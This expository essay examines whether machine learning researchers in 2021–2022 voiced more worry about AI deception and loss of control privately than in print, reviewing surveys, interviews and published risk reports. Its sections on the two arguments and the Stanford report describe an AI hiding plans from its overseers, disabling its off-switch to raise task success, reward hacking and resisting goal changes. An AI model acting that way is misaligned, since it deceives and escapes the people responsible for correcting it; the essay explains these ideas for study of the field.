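# Did machine learning researchers worry more about AI risk in private than in print? The surveys and interviews of 2021–2022

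## What has to be explained, and four candidate explanations

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Around 2020, its largest models became good enough at producing text and code that researchers started to publish papers and reports on the harm these models might do. Most of that work dealt with biased output, disinformation, lost jobs and other harms that existing models could cause. Little of it covered the danger that an advanced AI system might deceive the people in charge of it, or that people might permanently lose control of such systems.

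In 2022 two projects asked researchers about those dangers directly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, ran an anonymous survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers, most of them drawn from the same conferences. The median respondent in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of advanced AI, with human extinction as the example. A 5% chance of such an outcome would seem to deserve a paragraph in a paper on the risks of AI, but papers at the time rarely included one.

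The mismatch, here called the *writing gap*, is the difference between how much concern about deception and loss of control researchers stated in confidence and how much appeared in published work on large-model risk. Researchers may have been worried and kept quiet to protect their careers, but the gap alone doesn't establish this. People also leave things out of papers because they think them false, have never thought about them, or are writing about something else.

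### The models, the two communities and the dates

GPT-3, which the AI company OpenAI introduced in 2020, prompted much of the writing. It is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes for its predecessor, GPT-2. The design had hardly changed, but the larger model could perform new tasks after being given a few examples in its input.

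On 14 October 2020 researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3 under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what people said but not who said it. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises the discussion. It has separate headings for disinformation, bias and the economy, and lists nine ways of reducing bias. It gives one paragraph to alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what people actually want, and does not mention loss of control. The alignment paragraph opens with the example of a model that treats all words alike, though a reader cares far more about a wrong age than a misplaced preposition. One participant did call GPT-3 "completely alien" and no longer thought it silly to ask whether such a model had general intelligence.

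The topic's absence from the workshop summary is a small piece of evidence that fear for one's reputation doesn't fully explain such silence, since nobody at the workshop risked being named in print beside a strange opinion. But colleagues in the room could hear who was speaking, and four authors decided what went into the write-up.

In August 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues) introduced the term *foundation model* for any model, such as GPT-3, that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks.

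Academics who worried about AI in these years mostly belonged to one of two communities. AI ethics draws on critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics, and its researchers study fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. AI safety, which includes alignment research, goes back to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that machines more capable than people might cause human extinction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured the divide using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83% of collaborations were within one community, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. The divide is probably a little less sharp than this, since the study sorted papers by keyword and 51% of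 authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The data also run four years past 2021. Still, an ethics team writing about model risk would often have included nobody who researched losing control of AI.

The published work dates mainly from 2020 and 2021. Gates held the interviews in February and March 2022, and AI Impacts collected survey answers from 12 June to 3 August of that year. Both were finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the general public took up the subject. But some researchers had already changed their minds by the time they were interviewed or surveyed, and part of any gap between their answers and the published work could reflect another year or two of progress in the field.

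### Deception, loss of control and two arguments

A model *deceives* its overseers when it gives them a false picture of its aims or behaviour because doing so serves its objective. For example, a system that runs a company might need the board's approval for each plan and find that the board rejects plans that mention layoffs. If it then starts leaving the layoffs out of its summaries, it is deceiving the board. A chatbot that gets a date wrong is only mistaken, and when a propagandist uses a chatbot to write fake news, the deceiver is the propagandist. The distinction matters for anyone counting papers, because disinformation was a standard topic in 2021 and deceptive models were not.

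*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems whose actions harm them. When Gates (2022) asked about long-run risks in *Interview with David Duvenaud*, Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, described how this could happen without a machine rebelling. Opaque systems would come to make most of a society's decisions, and by the time people noticed that something had gone wrong, switching the systems off would wreck the economy.

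Two arguments are supposed to show why such things might happen. The *alignment argument* holds that highly capable systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The old illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that this included his food. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gives a more exact version in a passage that AI Impacts put to its respondents. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values.

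In a toy example, a factory has 100 hours of labour to divide between production, *x*, and maintenance, *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 100. Its managers tell an AI system to maximise output, and output this month depends only on *x*, so the best solution is *x* = 100 and *y* = 0. The harm comes from the managers forgetting to include maintenance in the objective, rather than from any bias against maintenance built into the system.

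According to the *instrumental incentives argument*, highly capable systems will have reason to avoid being shut off or limited, whatever their goal. Suppose a system will finish its task with probability 0.9 if it keeps running, but there is a 0.2 chance that its operators switch it off first. Its chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A plan that begins by disabling the switch raises that chance to 0.9. A system that ranks plans by their chance of success will rank that plan higher, unless something in its objective counts against tampering with the switch. The incentive is called "instrumental" because the calculation doesn't depend on the task, and staying on is useful for nearly any purpose.

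A researcher can accept the alignment argument without the instrumental incentives argument, or the reverse. They might expect systems to end up with the wrong objectives all the time and still trust that people could switch them off, or expect a system to protect its own operation but think its designers will have got the goal right. The case for worry about loss of control is strongest when both arguments hold, because the system would then have the wrong goal and a reason to resist correction, which it could do by deception, among other ways.

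### Four explanations

The *reputational explanation* is that researchers were concerned but kept their concern out of print because they expected it to hurt their standing, their reviews or their careers. They had some grounds for this. In the memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, an AI safety researcher recalls open mockery from colleagues before 2016. Critics dismissed Bostrom's book on superintelligence as "philosophy" and Russell as a representative of an older school of AI. After 2016 the reactions grew more polite. When the author told strangers at conferences that the work was about stopping AI from killing everyone, they would say this was cool and go on to talk about computer vision, which made the author feel like a cult member whose acquaintances wanted to change the subject.

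All of this shows that raising the topic had a downside, but it doesn't show that the strangers were hiding a worry of their own. In the author's account, they seem to have been sincerely uninterested, which counts against the reputational explanation.

*Sincere scepticism* is the view that researchers left the risks out because they judged them implausible or negligible. Some certainly did, since a quarter of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics, about common objections to AI risk. Of these, 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 43% that talk of catastrophic risk is generally overstated. Someone who believes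 all three has little reason to discuss loss of control in a paper.

The *unfamiliarity explanation* is that researchers left the risks out because they had not met or thought through the arguments. Field asked respondents how well they knew various concepts, including "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind the instrumental incentives argument. About 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (Field's abstract says 21% had heard of it, which conflicts with the table, where 37% knew at least a little.) The respondents least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such concepts, but this correlation is limited evidence for the explanation. Professional safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, know the vocabulary and hold the concern as part of their job. The lack of concern may also come first, since people who find the topic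 silly will not read up on it. And a person can understand why a machine might resist being switched off without having met the term "instrumental convergence".

Unfamiliarity could produce the writing gap without anyone concealing a belief. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* claims that most machine learning researchers have nothing like a probability of AI catastrophe in mind. They work with a cautious standard of evidence and filter out hypotheses that seem to lack support. If that is right, a researcher who enters "5%" in a survey may be producing the number for the first time. The survey would then show more concern than the papers did because researchers had formed no such belief before they were asked.

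On the *scope explanation*, researchers gave the risks some credence but thought them too distant, or unsuited to papers on current models. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, wrote that current foundation models "may be far from posing such risks". According to *Diary of a Doomer*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, moved fairly early from calling the worry nonsense to calling it valid, good for a few people to think about, and less pressing than other problems. Andrew Ng's remark that worrying about AI risk was "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" could fit either scope or scepticism, since it is hard to tell whether he meant that the risks were distant or that they would never arise.

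Field's figures suggest that many people believe in the danger to some degree but give it low priority. In that survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These shares add up to 119%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. They may have had different catastrophes in mind, such as misuse of weaker systems, but we would expect this combination if the scope explanation were right. Researchers may also stay silent for moral reasons. Critics on the ethics side argue that attention to speculative catastrophe draws money and talent away from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument, and an author who accepts it will leave loss of control out of a paper on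 principle.

The four explanations do not cover every case, and Duvenaud's is hard to place. He told Gates that he had spent about 400 or 500 hours on AI safety research and had started safety papers but given up halfway. Such papers usually state a problem and demonstrate it in a toy world, and after he had thought about the problem for a while, the point felt too obvious to publish. Other people then wrote nearly the same papers, and he came to think them valuable. He called his own attempts "invisible" and was a little ashamed of having dropped them. By his account, neither fear nor doubt kept his worry out of print. The scope explanation comes closest, if we broaden it to include judgements about what is novel enough for a paper.

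### How the explanations mix

The same explanation need not apply to everyone. A quarter of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while 48% put it at 10% or more, and no single explanation is likely to account for the silence of both groups. Several explanations can also apply to one person. A doctoral student might half remember the alignment argument from a podcast, think it will matter in thirty years if ever, and suspect that a reviewer would strike any paragraph about it. Even without the reviewer, the student wouldn't write the paragraph. When each of several causes would be enough alone, there is no clear way to assign each a percentage of the silence.

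These explanations can also reinforce each other. If worried researchers stay quiet to protect their reputations, their colleagues may remain unfamiliar with the arguments because they never hear them. Colleagues may also mistake the silence for expert judgement. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a *New Scientist* essay, describes this happening to its author, who knew the arguments about power-seeking machines before 2012 but assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, the author concluded that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Social scientists call the extreme form of this *pluralistic ignorance*, in which many members of a group hold a view but each wrongly believes that few others do. Researchers usually detect it with a *meta-question*, which asks respondents to predict how others will answer, and then compare the predictions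 with the actual answers.

### What each explanation predicts

The first step in testing the explanations is to separate two kinds of concern. *Elicited* concern is what a person states when asked directly about a risk. *Volunteered* concern is what a person raises unprompted. The two can differ enormously. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024, well after the topic had become public, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked each person, in an open question, what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% gave answers about alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation.

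O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a corrective to surveys that ask for probabilities of doom, which they think hide the uncertainty and variety of researchers' opinions. Their criticism is reasonable, but the open question is also biased, because it records only each person's top concerns. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and is nearly certain of misinformation could honestly name misinformation. A low figure for extinction when researchers volunteer their concerns is therefore consistent with a substantial one when they are asked about it directly. A published paper on risk is more like an answer to the open question than to the direct one.

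The table sets out what each explanation, if it held for most researchers, would lead one to expect.

| What one can observe | Reputational | Sincere scepticism | Unfamiliarity | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous answers | Clearly more concern than in print | Little concern, with many answers at or near zero | Some concern, widely scattered and sensitive to wording | Some concern, with low priority for work on it now |
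| Volunteered concern | Rare in public, common in confidence | Rare everywhere | Rare until someone explains the arguments | Rare on current models, commoner when talk turns to the far future |
| Stated reasons | Reviewers, funding, fear of sounding like science fiction | Specific flaws in the arguments | "I haven't thought about it"; views shift in conversation | Too early, another field's job, nothing to test yet |
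| Beliefs about colleagues | They would disapprove, perhaps wrongly estimated | They share the doubt | Vague, or trust that somebody has checked | They accept the concern but expect it in other papers |
| Behaviour once speaking became cheaper | The same people speak up quickly, with private views unchanged | Little change unless new evidence arrives | Speech grows as the arguments spread, and private views change with it | Speech grows as capable systems come closer |

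Anonymous answers mostly help distinguish sincere scepticism from the other explanations. Concern volunteered in a confidential setting is stronger evidence for the reputational explanation, because someone who has been keeping quiet about a worry should not need much prompting once it is safe to talk. Stated reasons are the most direct evidence but also the easiest to distort, since few people like to admit that they kept quiet out of fear, and "it's out of scope" is a respectable alternative.

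The bottom row is at best an imperfect natural experiment, because the drawbacks of speaking changed after 2022 along with other things. Public talk of extinction became ordinary. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that leading researchers routinely debate the odds and put them at 10%, 20% or higher. But the models also improved and the arguments reached far more people, so three of the four explanations predict more speech over the same years. Checking whether private views moved along with public ones could tell them apart, but that requires repeated measurements of both.

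### Why a gap does not settle the matter

Bayes' rule makes the point exactly. Write *E* for an explanation and *G* for the observation of a writing gap. The probability of the explanation once one has seen the gap is

P(*E* | *G*) = P(*G* | *E*) × P(*E*) / P(*G*)

where P(*E*) is the probability one gave the explanation beforehand, P(*G* | *E*) is how likely a gap would be if the explanation were true, and P(*G*) is the overall probability of a gap, found by adding up P(*G* | *E*) × P(*E*) over all the explanations. The figures below are invented for illustration. They give each explanation the same starting probability and treat the four as rivals, only one of which is the main cause.

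| Explanation | Starting probability | Probability of a gap if true | Product | Probability after seeing a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | about 38% |
| Scope | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 | about 29% |
| Unfamiliarity | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.150 | 25% |
| Sincere scepticism | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | about 8% |

The products add up to 0.6, and dividing each by 0.6 gives the last column. A gap is very likely if people are hiding a concern. It is nearly as likely if they hold the concern and save it for other papers, and not much less likely if a survey question makes them form an opinion on the spot. A gap is possible even if researchers are generally sceptical, because of *nonresponse bias*, the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. A sceptic may see a questionnaire about the future of AI and delete it. The interviews have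 a similar problem. Gates left AI safety out of the invitation, which should have helped, but reported a very low response rate and a sample tilted towards friendly people.

In this example, the gap cuts the probability of sincere scepticism from 25% to 8%, so it counts against the idea that researchers as a body thought the risks negligible. It does little to distinguish between the other three explanations. The reputational explanation is the most likely, but at 38% it is still more likely false than true. Its lead also depends on the starting probabilities. If the scope explanation starts at 40% and the others at 20% each, scope becomes the most likely at 45%, and the reputational explanation falls to 29%.

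Evidence changes the result much more when its probability differs between the explanations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that many researchers in confidential interviews mention fear of reviewers without being prompted, and that this has a probability of 0.5 under the reputational explanation and 0.1 under each of the others. Starting from the percentages in the table, and assuming the two observations are independent given each explanation, the probability of the reputational explanation rises from 38% to 75%. It would have fallen if the interviews had produced almost no such remarks.

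## Measuring what was published on large-model risk, 2020–2022

The calculations above assumed a writing gap. To check this, we need to know how much concern researchers expressed in print about deception and loss of control. We can look at whether a text mentions a risk, how much space the risk gets, and what stance the authors take towards it, though all three measures can mislead.

### Mention, space and stance

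A keyword search can cover thousands of papers in an afternoon, but the same word can refer to different concerns. "Safety", for example, may mean that a self-driving car brakes in time. A search also misses authors who describe a risk in other words. Someone who writes that operators may be unable to correct a system's objective once it is running is describing loss of control without using the term. Counting mentions also gives half a sentence the same weight as a chapter.

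Counting the words or pages given to each topic solves that last problem and gives a rough idea of an author's priorities. But the count also depends on how much there is to report. By 2021 researchers had run many experiments on bias in language models and very few on models that mislead their overseers, so an author who feared both equally would still have had more to write about bias.

A paper's stance on risk comes closest to what a survey measures, but readers have to infer it from wording that authors choose with reviewers in mind. Both a sceptic and a worried researcher who wants sceptics to keep reading could write that current models may be far from posing a risk. If an author leaves out a risk, readers can't infer a stance on it.

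None of these measures uses the same unit as the survey. A respondent who gives an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance has not claimed that 5% of a report on risk should deal with it. Because we can't compare page counts directly with probabilities, we have to estimate the size of the writing gap by judging whether the published texts look like the work of people with the beliefs that the survey recorded.

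### The Stanford report

More than a hundred researchers contributed to Bommasani and colleagues' report on foundation models, which set out to cover the models' risks as well as their uses. If any mainstream work on large models raised concern about loss of control, this report should have, and it does in section 4.9, on AI safety and alignment. Alex Tamkin, Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx wrote the section, which fills about three and a half pages, under 2% of a report that runs to more than 200 pages with references.

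Those pages contain both arguments for worry. The four researchers explain the alignment argument through *reward hacking*, in which a system finds an unforeseen way to score well on a stand-in for what people want. In one of their examples, an aircraft-landing program earned a perfect score by applying large forces, which exploited a flaw in the simulator. They also give a version of the instrumental incentives argument in which an agent resists changes to its goal as well as shutdown. Such resistance would make it hard to build systems whose design errors people can still correct once the system is running, a property safety researchers call *corrigibility*.

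Most of this earlier thinking concerned agents that learn by maximising a reward, whereas GPT-3 only predicted text. Tamkin and his co-authors argue that goal-directed behaviour could emerge anyway. A model that learns to predict persuasive writing may pick up a general ability to argue, and a robot that learns by imitating videos might punch its operators if the videos include boxing matches.

They give two ways in which a model could become deceptive. It might copy deceptive behaviour from its human training data, or developers might train many agents together in a rich simulated world, which would encourage "skills like deception, misdirection, dissimulation, persuasion, and strategic planning". Only the second clearly fits the definition of deception used here, since a model that copies a liar's prose need not be serving any objective of its own. The report also has a section on misuse,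 in which people use models to deceive others with disinformation. A search for "deceive" would not distinguish between the two sections.

When the four discuss catastrophe, however, neither of the two routes they describe requires a model to deceive anyone. One is that the same model runs many important systems and fails in all of them at once. Suppose three safeguards each fail 1% of the time under unusual conditions. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If one model runs all three and the same input defeats it each time, the probability is 1%, or 10,000 times higher. The numbers are only an illustration, but the reasoning is theirs. The other route is that institutions use opaque models to maximise something simple, such as profit or GDP, and cause environmental or geopolitical harm in the process. This is close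 to the future that Duvenaud described to Gates.

They write cautiously, calling catastrophic risks "significantly more speculative" than misuse or security failures, though far greater in magnitude, and adding that AI safety has historically been "marginal" within AI research. They think current models may be far from posing such risks but are so general that safety researchers should revisit their old questions. This reads like an invitation to colleagues who had not taken the subject seriously. The four evidently knew that the field had low standing and put their names to the section anyway, which suggests that some people could accept the harm to their reputations, at least within a large collaborative report.

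Tamkin was also the lead author of the GPT-3 workshop summary, which appeared earlier in 2021 and does not mention loss of control. Within a few months, he helped to write three and a half pages on the subject for another document. His beliefs probably changed less in that time than the assignment did, so the scope explanation seems to fit. But this is only one case, and the workshop summary had to report what other people had said. A co-author may also have drafted the later document's passages on catastrophe.

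### What DeepMind's taxonomy left to other papers

In December 2021 a team of 23, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, published a classification of the harms that language models could do. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
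- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from people treating chatbots as human
- automation, unequal access and environmental damage

None of these headings covers loss of control. In the introduction, Weidinger and her co-authors explain that they excluded risks they expected to depend on capabilities "several years in the future", and they refer readers to the literature on existential risk and AI safety. They separately excluded risks that depend on superintelligence as Bostrom described it.

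Leaving these risks out does not show that the team doubted them. The same passage excludes the working conditions of the people who label training data, and that doesn't imply the team thought those conditions were fine. The team also included harms that had not yet happened. It marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", and the anticipated ones include cheaper disinformation, automated scams and computer viruses written with a model's help. It chose which future risks to include by how far off the necessary capabilities seemed, as we would expect if the scope explanation is right. The decision does involve a belief about timing, since a team that expected those capabilities within two years could hardly have left the risks out on these grounds. The team finished the work in summer 2021, so "several years" counts from then.

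Weidinger and colleagues nonetheless discussed deception in a passage on chatbots that might coax private information out of users. They wrote that conversational agents "can learn to deceive" and cited a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, in which two agents that learned from rewards negotiated in natural language. The agents learned to deceive because it helped them reach their goals, though no one had designed them to. This meets most of the definition of deception by a model, because the false picture served the agent's objective. But the victim was a rival negotiator, and Weidinger's team was concerned with harm to users' privacy. An agent that deceives the people responsible for correcting it is a different problem, and the team left such problems to other papers.

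At least one of those papers came from within the team. Zac Kenton, one of the 23, was the lead author of *Alignment of Language Agents*, published in March 2021. The paper deals with designers accidentally specifying something other than what they intended, whether in the data, the training process, or what the system should do in situations unlike those it trained on. It distinguishes agents that only communicate with people from "delegate" agents that act on a person's behalf. Researchers already had plenty of evidence of delegate agents gaming their objectives, and were just beginning to see it in language agents. The paper's conclusion lists deception and manipulation as particular concerns, alongside harmful content, acknowledges that few methods existed for fixing such problems, and calls for more research on them.

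In the same year, Kenton co-wrote a classification that set long-term risks aside and a paper that warned about deceptive language agents. As with Tamkin, a change of mind is an unlikely explanation, because Kenton knew the arguments, did not dismiss them, and had already discussed deception publicly. For Kenton at least, what each paper included seems to have depended on its purpose.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), by four researchers at UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, argued that safety should be a leading research priority. It named alignment as one of four problems ready for research, along with robustness, monitoring and the safety of the wider systems in which people use AI. It defined its subject as research that makes machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". That definition is broad enough to include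 loss of control, but it also covers more ordinary failures, such as a car that misreads the road in a once-a-decade storm. Measured by mention and space, Hendrycks and colleagues gave alignment as much prominence as anyone in mainstream machine learning did that year. Their stance on catastrophe is harder to judge, because the definition could satisfy readers who had never worried about catastrophe.

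These papers rule out the strongest version of the reputational explanation, that nobody could write about such risks and keep a career. They are weaker evidence against a milder version, because researchers at DeepMind or OpenAI had colleagues and managers who took alignment seriously, while a doctoral student in a computer vision group might not have. The papers also show that a machine learning researcher in 2021 could find the arguments in the ordinary technical literature, without reading Bostrom.

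Someone who looked only at the most prominent lists of risks would have missed all this. DeepMind (2021) called Weidinger's classification "comprehensive", even though its introduction listed exclusions. The classification then became a standard reference. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of published lists of AI risks, used a later version as its starting framework, partly because that version and its related papers were among the most cited in the review. The later version still had six areas and none for loss of control. The headings became much more widely known than the paragraph explaining what they omitted, so counting headings makes the published concern look smaller than it was.

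### Open disagreement

Other researchers wrote about large models from premises that make loss of control through such models seem unlikely. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models could be too big. They presented the paper that March at the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, described it in a UW News article as the first exhaustive review of the literature on the risks of rapidly growing language technology.

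These risks are mostly harms to people alive at the time. Training large models uses a lot of energy and so adds to climate change, which harms poor communities most, while the models serve people who are already well off. Text from the internet over-represents dominant and often hateful views, which the models repeat. Extremists can fill message boards with machine-written posts so that recruits feel surrounded by people who agree with them. The paper also describes how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation system turned his "good morning" into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew.

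Bender and her co-authors also argued that language models do not understand language. A language pairs forms (sounds or written words) with meanings. The training data contains only the forms, so the model has no access to the meanings. When models do well on tests of understanding, they are often exploiting accidental clues in the questions, as other researchers had shown by altering the tests to remove the clues. The output seems coherent because readers automatically look for a speaker's intentions behind any fluent text. Bender and her co-authors called the model a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together sequences of words according to how words tended to combine in its data, with no intention to communicate and no picture of the world or of the reader's mind.

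Someone who accepts this argument has a principled reason to leave deceptive models out of a paper on risk. Deceiving overseers seems to require some idea of what they believe, and on this view a language model has none. Bender and colleagues aimed the argument at claims about language understanding, so extending it to deception is an inference, though a natural one.

The inference can fail in two places. First, deception, as defined here, depends on what a system does and why training produced that behaviour. The negotiating agents in Lewis's experiment probably understood nothing in Bender's sense, but they still learned to mislead because training rewarded it. Second, the argument applies to models that learn from text alone, while Tamkin's section was largely about later systems that might learn by acting in complex environments, so a reader could accept the argument about GPT-3 and still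 worry about its successors.

The argument may or may not succeed, but its authors appear to have believed it. They published a contestable claim under a provocative title and asked the field to move effort away from ever larger models. That would be odd behaviour if they secretly feared that those models were about to become dangerously capable. They still took risk seriously, warning that applications built to mimic people convincingly bring a "risk of extreme harms". This is good evidence that some prominent writers on large-model risk were sincerely sceptical, but it doesn't show how common such scepticism was among machine learning researchers in general, most of whom did not write papers about risk.

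### The NeurIPS impact statements

The best published source for the views of ordinary researchers is the set of broader impact statements that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required in 2020. Every paper had to include one, covering "both positive and negative outcomes". NeurIPS was one of the two conferences from which AI Impacts drew its survey sample, so these statements come closer to the views of the surveyed population than a report by Stanford or DeepMind does, although the people who wrote them were not the same group as those surveyed.

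It was also easy to voice a worry in the statements, because they did not count towards the page limit and the organisers told authors that reviewers would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. But authors were asked about the impact of their own paper, and someone who had found a faster way to cluster data had little reason to mention extinction.

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) put the 1,899 papers in random order and read their statements, grouping passages into themes as they went. They stopped after 300 statements, when new ones were adding little. The table lists the kinds of impact they counted, and a statement could contain several.

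| Kind of impact | Typical content | Statements (of 300) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Faster training, lower costs | 90 | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | Skewed data, discriminatory decisions | 72 | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | Resistance to attacks, fewer errors | 64 | 21.3% |
| Privacy | Surveillance, protection of personal data | 58 | 19.3% |
| Generalisability | Methods that work on more problems | 46 | 15.3% |
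| Accuracy | Better predictions | 38 | 12.7% |
| Interpretability | Models that people can inspect | 31 | 10.3% |
| Environment | Energy use, climate modelling | 30 | 10% |
| Labour | Lost jobs, higher productivity | 19 | 6.3% |
| Media | Deepfakes and fake news | 18 | 6% |
| Democratisation | Making tools available to more people | 17 | 5.7% |

The most common theme was efficiency, which is usually a selling point rather than a risk. Only 31 statements (10.3%) discussed when effects might occur, and these usually did no more than distinguish immediate effects from later ones. Another 62 (20.7%) made recommendations for using AI safely and effectively, such as checking a model's assumptions, keeping a human involved in medical decisions and developing ways to detect deepfakes.

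Nanayakkara and colleagues report no theme of advanced AI or loss of control, but some statements may still have mentioned it. They built categories from recurring material and then counted only selected themes, so two or three remarks about runaway systems might never have become a category. The sample could also have missed such remarks. It included 300 of the 1,899 statements, so each statement had about an 84% chance of being left out. If ten statements in the whole set discussed loss of control, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be about 0.84^10, or 18%. With 17 such statements, it would still be about 5%. The study does show that the subject was much rarer than bias or privacy, since a theme of that size would have been hard to overlook.

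Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) avoided the sampling problem in *AI Ethics Statements* by collecting all 1,898 statements that remained after the conference withdrew one paper. They counted the words used, and among those they linked to society, "privacy" appeared 403 times, "biases" 334, "bias" 307, "fairness" 243 and "safety" 202. At most 202 statements, or 11%, therefore used the word "safety", and some of those were surely about cars and robots. "Safety" was also the last of the 30 words on their list, so a word such as "misaligned" could have appeared 200 times without being listed. The word counts therefore can't establish that loss of control was absent either, and finding out would require searching the full set of statements.

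The average statement in the same data had 169 words, but the longest, in OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, had 4,337. That paper alone raised the average for the 35 papers on language processing from 223 words to 340. Ashurst and colleagues describe its statement as a detailed discussion of misuse, fairness and energy use. The researchers had as much room as they wanted, and OpenAI's stated mission concerned artificial general intelligence, so neither a shortage of space nor a lack of exposure to the arguments about its risks can explain why they emphasized these issues when writing about the model they had just built.

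Most authors put in far less effort. About 10% effectively declined to write a statement, and among theory papers the figure was 25%. Authors also used more positive language than negative, with an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" per statement and 3.6 of "negative". In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, so there is no matching set of statements from that year to show whether concern was growing.

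In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers about writing broader impact statements. About three-quarters had submitted a paper to the conference. The great majority had spent less than two hours on the statement. Some felt unqualified to write one, and some theorists thought their work was too far from any application for them to do more than speculate. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent said. The sample was small and recruited online, so the percentages may be off, but someone who sees the statement as fiction is unlikely to use it to reveal much of what they believe about the long-run future of AI.

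We can illustrate this with Bayes' rule, again using invented numbers. Suppose that 2% of researchers who worry about loss of control would mention it in the impact statement of an unrelated paper, and that 0.5% of those who don't worry would mention it too, perhaps to dismiss it. Then 98% of worried authors and 99.5% of unworried ones would leave it out. If we initially thought there was a 50% chance that a given author was worried, reading a statement that omits the subject should lower that to 49.6%. From reading a thousand more such statements, we would learn that mentions are rare, but we could not estimate how many authors were worried without knowing how often worried authors mention the subject, which none of these studies measured.

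## Measuring anonymous concern with the 2022 expert survey

Papers reveal very little about how worried their authors were. The obvious alternative is to ask researchers in confidence, as AI Impacts did on a large scale in the summer of 2022.

### Who took part, and on what terms

AI Impacts started with a list of everyone who had published at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2021. It split them at random between its own survey and one run by other researchers, then looked for email addresses in papers, public sources and its own records. It emailed about 4,271 people and received 738 responses, some partial. With a response rate of 17%, nonresponse bias could have affected the results.

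The invitation described the topic in broad terms and did not mention AI risk, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). AI Impacts also offered most people money, settling on $50 in the final round after some experimenting. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the lead researcher, Katja Grace, describes trying different logos on the invitation, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long associated with warnings about AI. The response rate was 8–9% whatever the logo, and repeated reminders raised it to about 17%. Grace says the logo test was not a careful experiment, but the similar rates give no sign that the logo attracted or repelled many people.

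The survey's opening page described it as a study of progress in AI and asked for best guesses. AI Impacts promised to keep responses anonymous in everything it published, though the survey software recorded each person's location and IP address. The reputational explanation is mostly about how people such as reviewers and heads of department might react, and they had no way to find out who had given human extinction a 20% chance.

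At the end of the survey, respondents could choose to be publicly listed as participants. AI Impacts' list has more than 200 names, including David Duvenaud's, whose views on long-run risk Gates recorded the same year. The list doesn't link anyone to an answer, but these people evidently didn't mind colleagues knowing that they had filled in a questionnaire that mentioned human extinction.

Each person saw only a random selection of the questions, so the people who answered any one question should resemble the full 738 on average, although a small group can differ by chance. Anyone who had taken an earlier survey got the same questions as before, so that AI Impacts could compare their answers over time.

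None of the questions dealt with deceptive models, so the survey measures only the part of the writing gap that concerns loss of control. AI Impacts also didn't ask whether respondents had ever kept a worry out of a paper. It asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research. The answers would have measured sincere scepticism fairly directly, but its summary of results omits them.

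### The chance of an extremely bad outcome

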